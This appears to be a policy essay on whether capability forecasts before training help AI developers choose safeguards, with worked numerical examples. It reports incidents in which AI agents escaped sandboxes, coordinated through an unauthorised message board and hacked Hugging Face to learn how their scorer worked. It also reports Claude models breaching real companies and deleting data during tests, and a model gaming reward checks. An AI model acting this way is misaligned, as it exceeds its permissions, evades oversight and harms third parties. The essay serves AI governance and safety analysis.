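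The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cyber level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same change for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three changes happened. Many forecasters considering the third had doubted that models would meaningfully help non-experts.

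The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows how modest this performance was. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasters by, especially since the three risks are related. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework. A company that can change its own risk levels can make its forecasts impossible to check.

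In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) both underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Unlikely results do happen, but three in the same direction suggest that both groups tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress.

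The institute's later panels have made similar errors. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the real improvement was smaller than it appears from the scores.

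Another panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

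Some people have expected progress to be faster than it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. He also cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. So a regulator can't correct every forecast by assuming that progress will be faster than predicted. It would need to know who made each forecast and how.

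### The cyber trend and the models that exceeded it

In November 2025, the UK's AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

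A developer that had extended either curve to forecast its next model would have underestimated what the model could do. However, AISI did not offer its curve as a forecast, and says the evidence can't show when AI will reach a particular threshold.

When AISI left out any single model released before Mythos Preview, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the revision wasn't the result of one unusual model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. These results gave forecasters good reason to trust the faster trend, but forecasts based on it would still be too low if progress accelerated again.

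The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task so that it can compare models over time. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even if a developer correctly predicted that its next model would handle 40-hour hacking tasks, these tests couldn't confirm it.

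*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues more generally that a forecast date for crossing a threshold means little unless the threshold can be measured, the earlier results are comparable, and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the test. The work began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones and became an audit of whether the evidence could support such a forecast.

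One model name can refer to more than one version, so a forecast for "Mythos Preview" could have been right for one version and wrong for another. When AISI tested a newer version, it completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

AISI underestimated AI models again in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had expected the test to remain difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said no model had been expected to pass until the following year, Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad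 informática* reports.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the test in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A forecast that extrapolated from the number of attacks earlier models completed would have started from zero.

The test was somewhat easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into other machines. AISI had also switched off one Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation. No human defenders were present, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Part of the forecasting error may therefore have come from the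 test rather than the models.

### What developers' own forecasts can show

A developer knows more about its next model than any panel does, so its forecasts might be better. Outsiders can't yet tell, because no developer appears to have published a dated forecast of when its models would cross its next danger threshold and later reported how accurate the forecast was. The forecasts that the EU Code requires go to the AI Office, and companies don't have to publish them.

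The little evidence available from inside the companies isn't encouraging. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it couldn't make confident predictions about the buffer in its first policy. In 2026 OpenAI was still strengthening its controls when it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI may have had an unpublished forecast, but if so, it didn't lead the company to finish the new controls in time.

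Company leaders' public predictions are a poor substitute for formal forecasts. A chief executive who predicts rapid progress may attract customers and investors, while a manager who predicts that the next model will be dangerous may delay it and make it more expensive. A company could therefore easily be too optimistic about useful abilities and too slow to forecast dangerous ones.

### When the doubling time decides the answer

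An illustration shows how much a forecast can depend on one uncertain number. Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and its next model will be ready in nine months. A rule treats any model with a horizon of 60 hours or more as dangerous. If d is the doubling time in months, the expected horizon of the new model is:

H = 16 × 2^(9/d)

If the horizon doubles every four months, the new model reaches about 76 hours and crosses the threshold. If it doubles every seven months, the model reaches about 39 hours and stays well below the threshold. Both rates are plausible, since AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 months over one winter.

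The starting point can also change the answer. If the current model's true horizon is 12 hours instead of 16, the new one reaches only 57 hours even at the faster rate. Developers could easily make an error of this size when their best models can already complete most of the longest tasks in a test.

A regulator that had to approve or refuse the run would get opposite answers from the two doubling times. The uncertainty would be easier for the company's security team to handle. Models reach 60 hours after about 7.6 months at the faster rate and about 13.3 months at the slower one. If new security takes six months to build, the team has to start within about seven weeks at the faster rate, or about seven months at the slower. If it started now and progress was slow, the security would be ready roughly seven months early. That would cost money, but probably much less than planning for the slower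 rate and finishing nearly six months late if progress was fast.

The company could also use both rates to schedule its tests. It might plan a full evaluation for month six, before even the faster trend reaches the threshold, and use the result to decide when to test again.

### What an alarm is worth

A second illustration treats the forecast as an alarm. Suppose 10% of planned training runs would produce a model that crosses a danger threshold. The forecast correctly identifies 70% of these runs, and it raises a false alarm for 20% of the runs that would stay below the threshold. Out of 1,000 runs:

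| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model crosses the threshold | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Model stays below it | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 runs that the forecast flags, only 70 (28%) cross the threshold. Of the 750 that it clears, 30 (4%) still cross it. False alarms outnumber correct ones because 900 of the 1,000 runs stay below the threshold.

The forecast is still useful. Without it, each run has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. An alarm raises that chance to 28%, and a clearance lowers it to 4%. A company that could afford extra security for only a quarter of its runs would protect many more of the runs that cross the threshold by following the alarms than by choosing at random.

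These percentages depend on how common dangerous runs are. If half of all runs would cross the threshold, 78% of the same forecast's alarms would be correct, but 27% of the runs it cleared would cross the threshold. As models get closer to a threshold, more runs will cross it, so an alarm becomes more reliable but clearing a run becomes less reliable.

Nobody has measured these rates for real forecasts, and doing so would take a long time. In this example, with ten frontier runs a year, about one would cross the threshold each year. After ten years, a forecaster who catches 70% of these runs on average would probably have caught between five and nine out of ten. Someone who catches only half on average could easily have done as well. Officials could learn faster by also scoring predictions of more frequent events, such as the results of particular tests.

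### Which uses can tolerate the error

A forecast can be quite inaccurate and still be useful for deciding whether to prepare safeguards. In the second illustration, suppose extra security costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million if the model crossed the threshold. After an alarm, the chance of crossing is 28%, so the expected saving is 28% of $200 million, or $56 million. The security is therefore worth buying even though the alarm is probably false. A company can also keep using the security for later models.

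Forecasts used to schedule tests can also be somewhat inaccurate, because the test results correct them. If evaluations during training caught 80% of the dangerous models that the forecast had missed, six of the 30 would go undetected. Underestimating the pace of progress is more serious than overestimating it, which only makes the company test earlier than it needs to. The company should therefore set the test date by the fastest plausible trend instead of the average one. The EU Code's safety margins similarly have to allow for errors in past assessments.

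Exempting a run from other duties is riskier, because the model might not be examined again until training has finished. Such an exemption, like the one in the original SB 1047, suits developers far behind the frontier. For a frontier developer, even a 4% chance that the forecast is wrong may be too high if the exemption also removes the duty to secure the weights.

Refusing a training run requires much more accurate forecasts. A regulator that relied on the alarms in the second illustration would block 180 harmless runs to stop 70 dangerous ones, and would still approve 30 others that would cross the threshold.

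Supporters of licensing could reply that a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify many mistaken refusals. Even so, the forecast affects the decision only if the highest acceptable chance of crossing the threshold is between 4% and 28%. If 4% is already too high, the regulator should refuse the cleared runs as well, and if 28% is acceptable, it should approve every run. Nobody has agreed on a highest acceptable chance for AI.

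A permit that depends on precautions, like those for high-risk biology, could work with a less accurate forecast. In the first illustration, the regulator would let the run go ahead only once the developer's security was ready for a 76-hour model. The regulator would not have to decide which doubling time was right.

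## Whether a model can do harm before it is released

Howard claims that developing a model can't be harmful. If that is true, developers can wait until release to test their models, and duties that apply before training have little purpose. METR argued against this conclusion on 17 January 2025, when many companies' policies focused on testing before public deployment.

Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger the people who use them. A car maker runs crash tests before it sells a car, because the car is not a danger to anyone until someone drives it. METR argued that a powerful model can endanger the public while its developer is only storing it or using it in-house, and compared AI developers with researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and have to secure them from the start. It named three dangers: theft, misuse by employees, and models that pursue goals nobody intended.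 In-house use increases the last two. METR accepted that tests before release were probably still necessary.

### Four routes to harm

Thieves can take a model's weights as soon as the developer has saved them. An assessment before training helps most with this risk, because good security can take longer to build than the model. Training is also hard to undo. As METR pointed out, a company can withdraw a model from the public or stop using it, but the weights can still be stolen. The company could delete them, but few would after paying for the training, and any stolen copy would remain.

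Anthropic began a large security effort only after it had started training its Mythos models. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By then, reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview had been under way since at least February. A good forecast before training might have led Anthropic to start the effort before there was anything to steal, whereas tests during training come too late for that.

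Employees could misuse a model for their own ends. The main protections are limits on access, filters and records of use, and a company can set these up after training, before it gives staff the model. Testing the model at that point works about as well as forecasting its capabilities before training. The company also has to apply the filters to everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025 but didn't cover contractors' chats until April 2026. Contractors had an opportunity to misuse the models in that period, though this doesn't mean any of them did. A forecast would have added little, because Anthropic already knew the models needed filters.

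A company may also use an unsafe model internally without ever releasing it. Anthropic has a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and The Next Web reports that the company has no plans to release it. A test required before internal use would cover that model, unlike one required only at release, and would give better evidence than a forecast. METR wanted companies to do at least this much testing before using a model widely.

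An unreleased OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods repeatedly escaped its sandbox, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor's blog relaying OpenAI's disclosure of 20 July. OpenAI paused internal access and later restored some of it under tighter controls, so staff had been using the model before the company had controls that worked.

Finally, a model that acts as an agent could do harm on its own during training or testing. A test before internal deployment comes too late to prevent harm during training. Engineers also have to choose a sandbox for the first test before they know what the model can do, so they need a forecast. But they can base that forecast on the model's latest checkpoint instead of making it months earlier from much smaller models.

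### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that one of them drove the July attack on Hugging Face, though agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI was evaluating the models on ExploitGym, which tests how well models find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers.

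The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. From 8 July they got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also have changed private source code, but Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

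Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

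The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the earlier incidents in training were outside the investigation's scope, so the account of what OpenAI knew beforehand comes mostly from OpenAI.

That account shows the company had seen the behaviour well before July. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file. Later that month an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations two days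 later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI had also partly foreseen the agents' hacking ability, since it ran ExploitGym to measure it. But it hadn't expected a large number of agents to use that ability together to attack another company.

### The breaches Anthropic found

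OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests of a kind that Anthropic regularly runs before release. An outside partner had built the test environments. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

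Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

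The models' hacking ability was unsurprising. They used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic had been testing for cyber skills since February 2025. Their behaviour was harder to foresee. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

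Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic had reported milder forms of this behaviour before, but admitted that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents.

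Such breaches were rare. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company running 100,000 similar tests would expect about four harmful runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that disclosures from two companies didn't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, though misbehaviour doesn't always harm outsiders.

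### An escape during training

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) identifies the agent as an internal research model. It was looking for information about someone who had written a blog post. When its search tool failed, it found a gap in the network controls and sent the chatbot a test question, then 18 more questions.

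The direct harm seems to have been slight, but the incident came after OpenAI had tightened its controls in response to the July attack. In its safety case for the run, the company had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an alert reached a human reviewer, but the run didn't stop automatically as it was expected to. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused other work on its most capable models.

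OpenAI had foreseen this behaviour well enough to penalise it in training. It was wrong about whether its controls would work.

### Whether a forecast would have prevented the harm

The July attack and the Claude breaches show that a model can do harm before release. Howard could reply that the developers had given these models tools and connected them to other systems, which he would count as use. A rule on use could be written to cover training and testing, but a rule that starts at release would not cover harm during either, including harm caused by the tests that companies run partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

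The damage was far below the level that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, so the incidents say little about how likely a catastrophe is.

A forecast before training might not have prevented these incidents. Someone could accept everything above and still argue that they were failures of containment and supervision. The Claude breaches fit that description well. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and checking an internet connection is much easier than forecasting a model's abilities. Supervision also failed. According to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the April incident went undetected for about three months, and nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

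Isolation isn't always an option. In a separate incident, reported on 4 August, the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic. Safety in such a test depends on how the model behaves and whether someone can stop it in time.

The argument about containment is less convincing for the July attack. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. OpenAI seems to have underestimated what the agents could do, so a better forecast could have justified stronger isolation before training began.

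But by late June responders could see what the agents were doing, which was stronger evidence than a forecast, and OpenAI still let the evaluation continue. A company that doesn't act on observed behaviour may not act on a prediction either. A formal forecast might have helped if senior managers had to read and approve it, because the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board that an internal team had noticed in May.

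The forecast would also have had to cover the right behaviour. Extrapolating from hacking scores might have shown that the new model would be better at finding software flaws, but not that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to cheat. Tests during training were more likely to reveal this. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on. Engineers who measured this at checkpoints could have seen the increase before the July evaluation.

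Monitoring might have worked even later. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company had studied the attack by then, so this probably overstates how well the system would have done against an unfamiliar one. Still, a day is long enough to stop an evaluation, though far too short to build security that would keep a well-resourced thief from stealing a new model's weights. Theft therefore remains the best reason to forecast before training.

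## Whether assessments before training change decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly paused, delayed or changed frontier training in 2026, usually after an incident or a worrying test. The clearest exception came in November, when Anthropic postponed a large run that had not started, although no incident had prompted it to. It did not publish a forecast of the planned model's capabilities.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Cause | Training or release |
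|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview | Signs of cheating during the run | Training |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month | Faults found in the environments and their review | Training |
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack; early evidence about Astra | Training |
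| From 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Tests of the model | Both |
| August | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments for several weeks | The breaches it disclosed in July | Training |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | An agent's escape during training | Training and internal use |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's October release | Internal tests | Release |
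| November | Anthropic moves its next pre-training run to January | A judgement before the run | Training |

No developer appears to have announced cancelling a frontier training run outright, and outside pressure has not clearly stopped one either. The US government's export restrictions in June and its request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 both concerned access to existing models.

The table probably understates how much forecasts influence decisions. A company that decides during planning to make a training run smaller has no duty to announce it, whereas a pause that affects hundreds of staff is harder to keep secret.

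### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.

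The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The company said the changes had cost it a great deal. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

OpenAI restricted Astra for a different reason, since Astra took no part in the attack. On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. From then on, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and evaluation. It also applied its strictest security to all Astra work, and many workloads had to wait until they met the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested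 that this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, more than three weeks after it had tightened its controls. This is a good example of acting on uncertain evidence, but the evidence came from testing Astra, not from a forecast made before training.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run is harder to classify. In August OpenAI said the run would stay on hold while staff used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and the company's safeguards. This closely resembles an assessment before training. But on 1 September OpenAI said it had "restarted" the run on 28 August, which suggests that training had begun before the hold. Either way, OpenAI used small runs to help decide whether a large one should go ahead, though only after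 an attack on another company prompted the hold.

### The September pause and a shelved release

Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, the agent that questioned a public chatbot on 20 September escaped from an OpenAI training run, which may not have been the same one. OpenAI then stopped other work on its most capable models for 11 days. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

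During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and tightened its network restrictions before resuming. It had tightened the same kind of controls in August, but those changes were evidently far from complete.

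On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

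OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was about release, because the model already existed. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and Reuters reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it protected customers and the public from a bad release but didn't protect the model from theft. Work on the Astra line also continued, and by December AISI was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

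### What Anthropic corrected during training

In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these habits developed, changed the training environments and resumed training. It lost three days of training as a result.

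A curve fitted to smaller models probably would not have predicted that the model would write notes to an imaginary reviewer. Monitoring during the run caught this behavior while it was still easy to undo. Anthropic had built the monitoring tools because it detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat only late in that model's training.

By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it was doing. So in April it froze changes to the environments and rebuilt the review process. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use and reinstated them only after repairing them. Some reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

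The August pause followed the breaches in outside tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic used the pause to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of the month, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

### The run Anthropic postponed

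On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that the company would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" to train the next generation (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

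Supporters of assessment before training want decisions like this one. Anthropic compared its safeguards with those it thought the next model would need, judged them inadequate, and waited. The comparison relies on assumptions about the next model's abilities, but Anthropic hasn't published a predicted score, a threshold the model might cross, or the standard its security has to meet in January, so outsiders can't check whether starting then is justified.

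The company is making other changes during the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now trains its most sensitive models on clusters with tightly restricted access. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time.

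One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pre-training one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on post-training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR could provide a more reliable check, because it has employee-level access to Anthropic and could confirm whether the company had scheduled the run for November and what the chips were used for instead.

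If the delay is real, it is a substantial concession, because American frontier companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day, though one day's trading isn't enough to establish why.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make the next generation more capable. Staff can still use the model for security and safety work during that time if the company judges it safe. The wait gives researchers time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei has proposed a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

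### Safeguards strengthened early

Even if a forecast delays nothing, it can matter by leading a company to start work on safeguards sooner. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks as a precaution. It has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since, so it already had several layers of safeguards to build on when Astra turned out to be Critical.

Anthropic's security drive in April is a stronger example. Its security team acted because it had seen "where agentic AI use was heading". The company reassigned product engineers and took some researchers off pre-training and reinforcement learning. Staff set the computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

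That effort came late for Mythos Preview, which already existed, but early for the models after it. Anthropic had correctly predicted that its models would create more security risk, but it put too little of the effort into evaluations. "What this work missed was evaluations", it wrote, especially those run by outside partners, where the breaches happened.

### Pairing each risk with a control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to connect forecasts to safeguards before the final training run. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses key risk indicators, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, as proxies for the danger. It also chooses key control indicators, such as a security level or the number of times a month that users get past the filters, as proxies for the strength of the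 safeguards.

The developer pairs each risk threshold with the controls it requires. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on the Cybench hacking test must have the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk score and the strength of the controls determine the third. If the developer can't achieve the required control, it must pause development.

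The authors expect the controls to be the hardest part to change in practice, because developers have few safeguards against the worst risks. A company that cannot change its risk tolerance or its controls can only limit how capable its model becomes. If scaling laws predict that the planned model will exceed that limit, the company has to train a smaller one or wait.

Linking a test score to real damage is still hard, as Campos and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest asking experts which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The scores also go out of date. The best model had reached 82% on Cybench by the end of 2025, so a company using the fictional rule would have needed the stronger security by then.

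### Why early work can cost less

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk management while planning the training run. Developers can model the risks, set the tolerance, choose the pairs of risk and control thresholds, and use scaling laws to predict which controls they'll need. During training, they mainly have to measure the model and look for unforeseen dangers. Good containment takes a long time to build, and managers will find it easier to insist on it when no release date is approaching.

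The saving depends on how likely the company is to need the safeguards. Suppose a security project takes 120 days and costs $20 million, and the run will use 20,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour. The chips cost $960,000 a day. If the company finishes the project before training starts, it spends $20 million. If it waits for a test during the run to reveal the danger, and then has to leave the chips idle for 120 days, it spends about $135 million. Early work is cheaper on average if p, the chance of needing the project, satisfies:

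20 < 135 × p, or p > 0.15

The forecast from the earlier illustration, in which 10% of runs crossed a danger threshold, would determine whether the company starts now or waits. Without a forecast, the chance of crossing the threshold is 10%, and the company would wait. An alarm raises the chance to 28%, so the company should start now. If the forecast clears the run, the chance drops to 4%, which strengthens the case for waiting.

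When half of all runs would cross the threshold, the same forecast doesn't change this decision. The chance that a run will cross is 78% after an alarm and 27% without one, so the company should start building the safeguards early in both cases. As models become more dangerous, a frontier developer may reach the point where it should build the safeguards regardless of its forecast.

A company could rent out the idle chips or use them to serve customers, which would make waiting less expensive. But the calculation also omits the chance that someone steals the model before the test reveals the danger, and this risk could easily matter more than the cost of idle chips.

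### What makes an assessment bind

An assessment is more likely to change a decision if someone has already written down what the developer must do in response. A manager who hears only that there is "a 70% chance of crossing the cyber threshold" wouldn't know what to do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development for Critical models, and the company could apply that rule when Astra came close to the level. If going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, OpenAI also promises more generally to "respond appropriately", which could include slowing or stopping. This promise is weaker because OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable and which responses are appropriate.

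Someone also needs the power to stop the run and a reason to use it. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped an evaluation in June, before the Hugging Face attack, but let it continue. Under the August rules, teams should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Campos and colleagues propose making a named senior manager responsible for each risk and having a separate chief risk officer challenge that manager's decisions.

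An outside reader makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but can only influence the decision by seeing the assessment beforehand. METR and Redwood published their findings three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. OpenAI may have had the findings much earlier, but anyone relying on the published review could not have used it to question the restart before it happened.

A penalty matters if it is large compared with the cost of waiting. In the example above, leaving the chips idle for six weeks would cost about $40 million. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, roughly the cost of leaving that cluster idle for one day. The EU's fines are large enough to be comparable to the cost of delay.

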